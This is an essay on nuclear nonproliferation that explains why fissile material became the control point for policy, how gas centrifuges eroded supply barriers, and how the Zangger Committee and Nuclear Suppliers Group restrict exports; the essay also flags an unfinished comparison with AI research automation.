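# Fissile material as the control point of nuclear nonproliferation, and whether AI research automation has one

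## What a fission weapon needs and why controls settled on the material

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and terrorist groups that do not have them. It works through treaties, inspections, export licences and intelligence, and most of this work focuses on the weapon's fissile material. This is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, describe such materials as essential for all types of nuclear explosives, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons. Even a state with excellent scientists cannot build a weapon without them.

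### The two materials and how states make them

In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and it is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically. It is the main barrier to making a weapon from uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

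Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and the plutonium is left in intensely radioactive used fuel. Reprocessing extracts it chemically. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because it separates two different elements, but operators have to work remotely from behind heavy shielding.

Most nuclear power stations need neither of the two materials, because they run on uranium with roughly 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as low-enriched below 20 percent and highly enriched at 20 percent or above, while weapon-grade uranium typically contains 90 percent or more. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, of Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, point out that a country which uses low-enriched fuel once and then stores it has no easy access to weapon-usable material. The fresh fuel would need further enrichment,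 and the plutonium in the used fuel remains mixed with radioactive waste.

The gap between reactor fuel and weapon material is narrower than the percentages suggest. According to Bunn (2021), in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards*, enriching natural uranium to 4.5 percent takes about two thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, and a state with a plant that makes reactor fuel also has the know-how to make weapon material. The 20 percent line is also open to dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites independent analysis that uranium somewhat below it is usable in a weapon, though in larger amounts. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) lists China, France, India, Japan and Russia, five of the 31 countries with active nuclear programmes, as using separated plutonium as fuel.

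### Why knowledge could not be the control point

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of the weapon, although many people believed that the American monopoly rested on a few simple secrets. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out a system of international control. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb.

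Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that secrecy offered no lasting defence, because competent scientists all over the world already knew the basic physics and any attempt to police scientific inquiry would fail. Acheson's committee estimated that a country with the industry, scientists and ore to arm itself within five years might save as much as a year if it learned what the United States would have to disclose to negotiate a control plan. Withholding that information could usefully delay such a country, but would not keep it from getting the weapon.

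The consultants found a firmer barrier in physics. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they observed, the control problem would be vastly more difficult. Uranium, however, was "indispensable", and geologists expected high concentrations of it only under special conditions, so the areas to watch were limited. (Thorium could serve as a supplement, but only for someone who already had a fair amount of uranium.)

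The natural next step was to let nations run their own plants under inspection. Barnard and colleagues began with this idea and unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. Peaceful and military programmes follow the same course for much of the way, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single enrichment plant of the type then in use, and good people would not want the job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science and might fail to recognise a new kind of factory. They proposed instead that an international authority should own and run every "dangerous" activity. Nobody would then need to judge intentions, because a uranium mine in anyone else's hands would be a violation in itself and a clear warning.

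*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists four dangerous activities: mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium; enrichment; running reactors that produce plutonium and plants that extract it; and research on atomic explosives. The first three concern the supply of material. The report's plan would have left the rest of the field, such as radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors, to nations and companies.

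Some of this no longer holds, as the consultants partly expected when they warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They hoped that "denatured" material, altered to make it unsuitable for weapons, would make many power reactors safe to leave in national hands. Dilution does work for uranium, since a state would have to enrich it again before using it in a weapon. But the hope failed for plutonium, and the Union of Concerned Scientists concludes that every isotopic mix of it needs rigorous safeguards. The consultants also noted that the huge size of the wartime enrichment plants was "not a law of nature", and the far more compact gas centrifuge later proved them right.

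Two decades later, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested how far a newcomer could get with open knowledge. In the Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967, a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates tried to design a weapon using only unclassified sources. They produced a design for a "credible nuclear weapon" in three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records. The State Department described the design as workable in a notice at the time.

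The experiment is less conclusive than its reputation suggests. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that government reviewers had blacked out most of the evaluation, and that in the surviving fragments laboratory experts doubted the young physicists' confidence in their own work. Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken this objection somewhat. They show that James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's report, told officials in briefings that the experiment had succeeded, though the technical grounds for his verdict remain secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, because these were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and he thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints.

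There is little disagreement that the material is a greater obstacle than the design. Wellerstein says that a design on paper is nothing compared with producing the fissile material and building the device, and a cost appendix to the experiment's report lists plutonium production as the major expense. Design knowledge is still worth protecting, and governments do protect it, but they cannot recall what is already in libraries.

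### Where the effort of the first programme went

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, has the best-documented split of effort between producing the material and everything else. Bunn puts the material's share at more than 90 percent. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates costs to the end of 1945, which can be used to check that figure. The shares in the table are calculated from those estimates.

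| Site or item | Cost (million dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together account for about 84 percent. The figure reaches 90 percent only if the operating materials and heavy water are also counted, which seems reasonable but is a choice. President Truman, in his announcement of the Hiroshima bombing, quoted by Feiveson and colleagues, gave peak construction employment as 125,000 and said over 65,000 people were still operating the plants. A later programme would not need to repeat all of this, because the United States developed three enrichment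 techniques at once and also built a plutonium complex.

Bunn writes that most states could make at least a crude bomb if they had enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so most of the global nonproliferation effort goes into limiting access to these materials and the technology to produce them.

### The treaty, the agency and the inspections

No international authority ever took over the dangerous activities. The system that emerged still focuses on fissile material, as proposed in 1946, but states run their own plants and international inspectors check them. This is close to the arrangement that the consultants had thought hopeless.

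Its legal basis is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), which commit to pursuing disarmament. The other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons, never joined. The parties review the treaty every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on an outcome. The treaty's obligations still apply, but the conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

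The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) predates the treaty. It was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its mandate is to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to monitor nuclear material in non-weapon states, and these goals have sometimes conflicted. Feiveson and colleagues recount that in the 1950s and 1960s, after the speech, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied 30 non-weapon states with research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, and that both countries later worked to convert such reactors to low-enriched fuel. The agency has no legal authority over how states guard their material against theft.

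The IAEA uses safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Traditionally, a state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors confirm that none of it has gone elsewhere. Bunn compares this to an alarm bell, because inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting material, but the risk of early detection may deter it. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. The agreements vary widely in coverage. Non-weapon states in the NPT accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear-weapon states volunteer certain facilities, from which the IAEA selects some to inspect. Safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan cover only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

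### How much material there is

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, publishes the standard estimates of fissile material stocks. Its report *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,810 tonnes, made up of about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount from which one weapon is possible, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

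Most of the highly enriched uranium, about 1,100 tonnes, is in weapons or available for them. Most of the plutonium, some 430 of 570 tonnes, is not available for weapons, largely because Britain, France, Russia and Japan separated so much of it in civil programmes. International safeguards or monitoring cover about 165 tonnes of plutonium and 8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, together a little under a tenth of the world total. This includes all the material owned by non-weapon states, which promised not to build weapons: about 4 tonnes of the uranium and 47 tonnes of the plutonium, of which 44.4 tonnes are Japan's. Most of the material owned by states that already have weapons is not covered.

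India and Pakistan still produce fissile material for military use, North Korea has the capability, and IPFM believes Israel is producing it too. The effort to shrink the old stocks has stalled. Russia formally left its plutonium disposition agreement with the United States in October 2025, a few months after the United States ended its own programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium.

### The properties that made control possible

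Here, a control point is an input that a dangerous activity requires and that others can withhold or monitor. Fissile material is the control point of nonproliferation because of six properties, some of which hold better than others.

- It is indispensable. Every fission weapon needs it, and no common substance will do instead.
- It is scarce. Nature offers no ready supply, and production takes industrial plants and scarce expertise, though how large a plant depends on the technology.
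- Only one owner can hold a given kilogram at a time, and a weapon uses it up. A design, by contrast, can pass to a second state while the first still has it.
- It is detectable, within limits. Bunn sees a reasonable chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant, but considers secret centrifuge plants hard to find.
- It is countable. Inspectors can weigh and measure it, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates the size of arsenals partly from the material that each state has probably made. Without inspection the count is rough: about a decade ago Feiveson and colleagues put the uncertainty at 20 to 40 percent for countries that had not declared their military stocks.
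- It is separable from civil use, in that most reactors run without it. The enrichment plants that supply those reactors are the weak spot.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It ranges from agents that write code and run experiments under human direction to systems that would carry out a whole research programme themselves. Once the nuclear record is clear, we can ask whether AI research automation depends on any input with these six properties.

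## Why fissile material was scarce, and how the gas centrifuge changed that

Uranium turned out to be fairly easy to obtain, although the consultants of 1946 had hoped that deposits would be few enough to watch. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten weapons programmes and found that uranium resources influenced the choice between enriched uranium and plutonium in only one. Most of the states had enough uranium at home for either. Iraq bought uranium on the open market and also extracted it from phosphate fertiliser. Pakistan mines little uranium but has built a significant stockpile of weapons over four decades. The barrier was the next step, either separating the uranium isotopes or running a reactor and extracting plutonium from its fuel.

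### Diffusion plants and production reactors

The enrichment plants that shaped early views of the bomb used gaseous diffusion. Operators turn uranium into a gas and pump it through a porous barrier, which molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 cross slightly more easily. One step leaves the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 at most 0.4 percent higher in the enriched stream than in the waste (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). The gas therefore has to pass through a very long series of barriers, pushed by hundreds or thousands of large compressors.

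The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and enclosed 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, a city full of heavy industry. These figures come from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). A later study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the power demand of a diffusion plant at hundreds and perhaps thousands of megawatts.

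Other early methods were not much easier. South Africa developed its own enrichment process, which required huge capital investment and was not very efficient. Iraq tried electromagnetic separation, a method from the Manhattan Project, and made slow progress at great expense. It kept this work hidden until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, so the size of a program alone did not guarantee its discovery.

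The plutonium route avoids enrichment but needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. In the Manhattan Project this was cheaper than enrichment, though still hugely expensive. A reactor also gives off a lot of heat, and Grape and colleagues note that satellites can pick out reactor buildings, cooling towers and plumes of discharged heat. Israel's reactor at Dimona, which may have reached 150 megawatts of thermal power, has been publicly known for decades, though its details remain secret. The Atomic Energy Commission compared the two routes in 1960, in a study that the National Security Archive has published. The Commission considered reactors the proven method, but thought they needed more labour, more uranium and more specialised equipment than centrifuges and were difficult to hide.

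### Separative work and the value of an enrichment limit

Reactor fuel is already most of the way to weapon material because enrichment removes most of the unwanted atoms early on. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140. Reaching 90 percent then requires removing only about 130 more.

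Engineers measure the effort in separative work. It is not an amount of energy, since a diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant can do the same separative work with very different electricity bills. Wood and colleagues give the standard formula:

ΔU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the quantities of product, waste and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. V is a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The formula compares the total value of the product and waste with the value of the feed.

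The shares below come from this formula and assume a fixed amount of uranium-235, natural uranium as feed, and waste that is 0.3 percent uranium-235. The last column applies them to a hypothetical plant that would take twelve months to enrich natural uranium into enough 90 percent material for one weapon.

| Enrichment | Atoms left per 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90 percent already done | Time left |
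|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% | 12 months |
| 5% | 140 | 67% | 4 months |
| 20% | 35 | 89% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 60% | 12 | 97% | 9 days |
| 90% | 8 | 100% | none |

Different assumptions about the waste, and about whether the plant reuses leftover material, can change the 5 percent figure by roughly ten percentage points, but they matter much less at higher enrichment levels. The times also exclude any time spent rearranging the plant or turning the material into a weapon.

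An enrichment limit therefore gives other governments time to notice and respond if a state starts making weapon-grade uranium. A state that stops at 5 percent still has a third of the work ahead of it, which leaves them some months. If it stockpiles uranium at 20 percent, most of that time is gone, although it has not made anything that counts as weapon-grade. The time also shrinks as the plant grows, because a larger plant finishes the remaining work faster. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant just big enough to fuel one commercial power reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

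### From the giant plant to the centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier isotope moves towards the wall, and operators draw off the enriched and depleted gas separately. The isotope ratio in the enriched gas is 20 to 50 percent higher than in the depleted gas after a single machine, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer steps than a diffusion plant. It also uses much less power. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor, similar to a food services facility, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000.

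Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston proposed separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919, and in 1934 Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia became the first to do it, using chlorine. The Manhattan Project looked into centrifuges for uranium but dropped them because they kept breaking down. After the war the Soviet Union solved the problem with the help of German and Austrian prisoners. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went to the University of Virginia in 1958 and reproduced the centrifuge he had built for the Soviets.

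American officials quickly saw that the centrifuge could make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission believed that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Union Carbide reported that year that a small secret plant, enough for a few weapons, would generally not be too difficult to build and would need about four megawatts of power. The commission then paid the company to try the technology itself. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make all the components and had run a group of connected centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive, which draws on Kemp's research.

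Union Carbide also estimated how many years different kinds of country would need, and revised the figures in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with outside help | not possible alone | 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

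The later estimates are longer, although by then the company had some practical experience. Its basic conclusion stayed the same, and so did its view that the least developed countries could not manage alone. (The government has removed much of the 1964 study from the public version, so it is hard to tell what changed the company's mind about the timing.)

The centrifuge also became the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, which is why Wood and colleagues call it "essentially impossible to abandon". A state that wants its own plant can say it does not want to depend on foreign fuel. Buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper, but the saving is small. Even if national enrichment cost three times the market price, it would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 10 percent.

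### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Half a century after the Union Carbide studies, Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the technical barrier had largely gone. He thinks nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could stop. That centrifuge is less efficient than modern machines but good enough for a weapons programme.

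The evidence is mainly historical. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explained that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes in some twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also examined what the machine requires and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. The engineering and manufacturing tools needed to make centrifuges were state of the art in the 1950s, but ordinary industry caught up, and by his account this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most of today's developing countries could arguably assemble. Drawing on the same article, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*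 that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

Kemp's estimates of size and cost are far below the Oak Ridge figures. In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that produces enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. That figure is a lower bound, and it covers only the plant, not a whole weapons programme with its false starts. Most governments could afford even several times that amount.

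He also argues that such a plant is hard to find. It needs little electricity and can fit in an ordinary-looking industrial building. It also leaks so little gas that, according to Wood and colleagues, looking for a plant is impractical unless its location is already known. If a state can build the machines itself and hide the plant, export controls and inspections of declared sites both become much less effective.

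Kemp concludes that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. They could reduce the security threats that drive some countries to seek a bomb and strengthen the norms that make outcasts of leaders who do, as has happened with chemical weapons. "Half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever," he told MIT News. Others accept his technical finding but draw a different lesson. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection that includes a chapter by Kemp, Sokolski cites the ease of building and hiding centrifuges as part of a case for stricter rules on civil nuclear power.

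The histories are more convincing about developing a centrifuge than about the whole path to a weapon, because many of the countries never tried to complete that path. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges independently and built no bombs. Running many centrifuges together, which Union Carbide identified in 1960 as an important unsolved problem, is also harder than making a single good one.

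Researchers also disagree somewhat about how well a state can hide such a programme. Grape and colleagues conclude that none of the ten states they studied hid its activities well enough to avoid suspicion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study could not include a programme that nobody ever suspected, and others may suspect a programme without knowing where the plant is. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reports that heat probably revealed a covert enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea, although Wood and colleagues had thought that thermal imaging could not detect a centrifuge plant.

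### Why programmes still struggled

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery offers an explanation for why such accessible technology has not led to more nuclear-armed states, or at least to faster programmes. After acquiring a technology, a state must still make it work with its own industry and staff, fit it into a large programme, and cope with other governments' countermeasures. Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, such as why the designers chose one material over another.

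His main example is the design that A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole from a European enrichment company and later sold to other countries. The design wasn't a shortcut for Pakistan, because the plans were incomplete and inaccurate and the machine was more complicated than the simple type Pakistan had intended to build. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simple one on their own took two years on average.

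Management is the other half of the explanation. Montgomery draws on Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), which examines why Iraq and Libya failed to build nuclear weapons. He writes that regimes in which power depends on personal loyalty to a ruler seem to pursue the bomb more often than others, but succeed less often because they manage their programmes badly. Military regimes are an exception. Even Pakistan, which succeeded, let its uranium and plutonium programmes compete and hardly supervised Khan.

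Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and made little headway until several disaffected German engineers helped. It tested a machine only days before the war of January 1991. It had also explored several other enrichment methods, and in 1990 its leaders ordered the diversion of research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Libya bought centrifuge parts and plans but, according to Khan, lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". It may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

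Kemp agrees that institutions matter. He told MIT News that running a research and development programme is still the hard part, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for this reason. But he sees this as an obstacle for only a small subset of future proliferators, while Montgomery considers it much more general. Both may be right, because they consider different groups of countries. Most states that could build centrifuges have chosen not to build weapons, but they would not have Libya's problems if they changed their minds. States that want weapons badly enough to break their commitments often have weak institutions.

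Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation, because the borrowed designs slowed programmes down and the trade in parts exposed them. That is harder to accept, since Grape and colleagues consider Khan's help crucial to the rapid success of Iran's centrifuge programme. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya did and soon made the parts itself. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, but Montgomery agrees that enrichment has since added to its stockpile. And if using the stolen design was slower than developing a simple one at home, the next state may learn to avoid the black market, which would also leave fewer traces of its programme.

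A stronger reply to Kemp is that delay is valuable in itself. As Jenkins points out, Kemp accepts that controls make centrifuges harder to build. Controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time troubleshooting, and can keep them from building high-performance machines. The extra years are useful because governments and policies change. Sweden began research on nuclear weapons in 1945 and abandoned its plans when it signed the NPT in 1968. But delay only helps if somebody uses the time. Pakistan's programme took long enough for the United States and its allies to try to stop it, though the National Security Archive describes their attempt as half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first.

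### Whether lasers could lower the barrier again

Laser enrichment, which uses light to pick out one isotope, could make fissile material even less scarce if it becomes cheaper or more compact than the centrifuge. Of the laser processes discussed in the policy literature, Silex has come closest to commercial use. GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese nuclear company, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial-scale plant, but its decision to build depended on further tests. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* treats the application as a potential turning point for both nonproliferation and the industry, since no country had licensed such a plant before.

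The worry comes from the history of the centrifuge. Once a process is the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, more countries have a legitimate reason to want it. For lasers, this is still only a possibility. Argentina is exploring them, but the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes this as a long-term project without a clear timetable. Lasers did not supply the fissile material in any of the ten programmes that Grape and colleagues studied.

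### Which material states chose

The same ten programmes show what the centrifuge changed in practice. The table summarises the study's account of how each state's programme began and developed.

| State | First choice | Later change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Both | | Nobody knew which would work |
| Soviet Union | Both | | Wanted to master the same technologies as the United States |
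| South Africa | Uranium | | Had hoped to sell enriched uranium |
| Sweden | Plutonium | | Domestic uranium and reactor expertise |
| Israel | Plutonium | | French reactor and reprocessing plant |
| India | Plutonium | | Fitted its plans for civil reactors |
| Pakistan | Plutonium | Added uranium, which dominated until the late 1990s | Khan's centrifuge plans |
| North Korea | Plutonium | Added uranium | Khan's centrifuge technology |
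| Iraq | Plutonium | Uranium | Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 |
| Iran | Both | Uranium | Centrifuge help from Pakistan |

Of the eight states that came after the two superpowers, six began with plutonium alone. Sweden never seriously considered enrichment, because it thought the technology too demanding and expensive. All four states that changed course moved towards uranium, three of them after obtaining centrifuge technology from Khan. These ten cases, which exclude Britain, France and China, are too few for firm rules, but the pattern fits the technical history well.

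Grape and colleagues found that a state's choice of route did not clearly depend on whether it worked openly or in secret, or on the aircraft or missiles it planned to use. Foreign relations mattered most, because a state usually took the route for which it could get equipment or knowledge from abroad, either officially, as with the research reactors of the Atoms for Peace years, or through espionage and smuggling. The states that used civil programmes as cover got their plutonium from smaller reactors that ran on natural uranium, not from commercial power reactors.

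Exporters rarely shared reprocessing technology, and they restricted it further after France's dealings with Pakistan in the 1970s. This mattered in Iran, which started building a suitable reactor at Arak but gave it up, partly because it had no large-scale reprocessing work to go with it. Grape and colleagues therefore think that strict control of reprocessing can still make plutonium unattractive. They are much less hopeful about enrichment. They agree with Kemp that many states can build centrifuges and that attempts to prevent misuse have failed. They recommend concentrating on secret centrifuge plants, and they expect some of the most useful warnings to come from export control officials who notice orders for specialised materials and equipment.

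## How supplier states restrict the means of making it

Most states that tried to build a weapon needed equipment or knowledge from abroad, which gives exporting states a chance to refuse. Exporters began to coordinate their refusals more seriously after 18 May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which let it claim to have kept its word. Canada had agreed to supply CIRUS in 1956, a year before the IAEA was founded, and no international inspectors checked how India used it.

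### Two groups of exporters

The NPT already contained some common rules. Article III.2 bars parties from supplying a non-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. But the treaty does not list this equipment. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a list. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the history of this group, known as the Zangger Committee. Its members also wanted fair competition, since an exporter that insisted on safeguards could lose a sale to one that did not. Their list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The IAEA published it in September 1974, less than four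 months after India's test.

The committee's conditions are modest. A buyer outside the NPT has to promise not to use the supplies for explosives, accept safeguards on them and on any material they help to make, and pass them on only under safeguards. It can meet these conditions at one reactor while making plutonium for weapons at another. Committee members also have to be parties to the NPT, which excluded France, a major exporter, until it joined the treaty in 1992.

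In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany started a separate series of meetings in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), traces it to the 1974 explosion. The group published its Guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. It became active again because Iraq, a party to the NPT, was found to have bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed equipment. At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the group added a list of such industrial goods and began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

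| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First meetings | 1971 | 1975 |
| Governments in 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Goods covered | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | The same, plus technology and dual-use goods |
| Safeguards required | On the supplied items and material made with them | On all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities, since 1992 |

### One export request, step by step

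Suppose a company in a non-weapon state orders equipment for a uranium enrichment plant from a manufacturer in a state that participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The manufacturer needs an export licence from its own government, which has committed to the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the first part of IAEA document INFCIRC/254.

Officials check whether the equipment is on the trigger list. The list covers nuclear material, reactors and the main types of plant that process nuclear material, including enrichment and reprocessing plants. It also covers related technology and software. Officials are supposed to apply the controls to component parts too, so the buyer should not be able to avoid them by ordering the plant in pieces.

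The buyer's government must then give a formal assurance that excludes any use resulting in a "nuclear explosive device". The assurance makes no exception for peaceful explosions, which closes the loophole India had used.

The buyer's government must also have an agreement in force that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards, including material in plants it builds later. The NPT already requires this of its non-weapon states, so the condition mainly affects states that stayed outside the treaty. If the agreement ends, the buyer's government has to accept new safeguards on the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and buyer governments should arrange other checks, and a buyer that rejects them should return the goods on request.

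There are exceptions. Suppliers may provide items that are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant, provided the plant itself is under safeguards. The condition also does not apply to contracts from before April 1992 or, for a supplier that joined the group later, to contracts from before it joined. (China later relied on this last exception in Pakistan.)

The supplier and buyer governments also agree on how well the buyer must protect the equipment and material against unauthorised use, and on who is responsible during transport. This partly makes up for the IAEA's lack of legal authority over how states guard their material, because the supplier can make meeting the agency's recommended standard a condition of sale.

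The buyer may pass the equipment to a third country only if that country gives the same assurances. The original supplier must also consent to any such transfer of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water equipment, or of weapon-usable material. This requirement also covers equipment of the same type that the buyer has derived from the original, such as copies.

An order for enrichment equipment faces further conditions, most of which also apply to reprocessing. The 2003 edition of the Guidelines, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (2003), only required suppliers to "exercise restraint" and encourage buyers to consider alternatives to a national plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on firm criteria in 2011, a decision the Obama White House welcomed in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011). The buyer's country must now belong to the NPT,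 comply with it fully, and not be under IAEA investigation for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement. It must also follow the Guidelines itself, report effective export controls to the United Nations Security Council, and meet agreed standards of security and safety. Finally, it needs an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider information and access, or, for the time being, a regional inspection arrangement such as the one between Argentina and Brazil.

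For enrichment equipment, suppliers also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium beyond 20 percent. With established technologies such as the centrifuge, they try to deliver working machines without the design and manufacturing knowledge that would let the buyer make more. Withholding that knowledge probably restricts buyers more than the 20 percent limit does. A plant that enriches uranium to 20 percent has already done most of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and a government can later break its promise. But a buyer that cannot copy the machines still depends on the supplier for a second plant.

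Before deliveries start, the supplier's government consults the other participants about the terms. Even if the buyer meets every condition, the government should refuse the licence unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation. The group adopted this principle in 1994 because some states might belong to the NPT without intending to comply with it.

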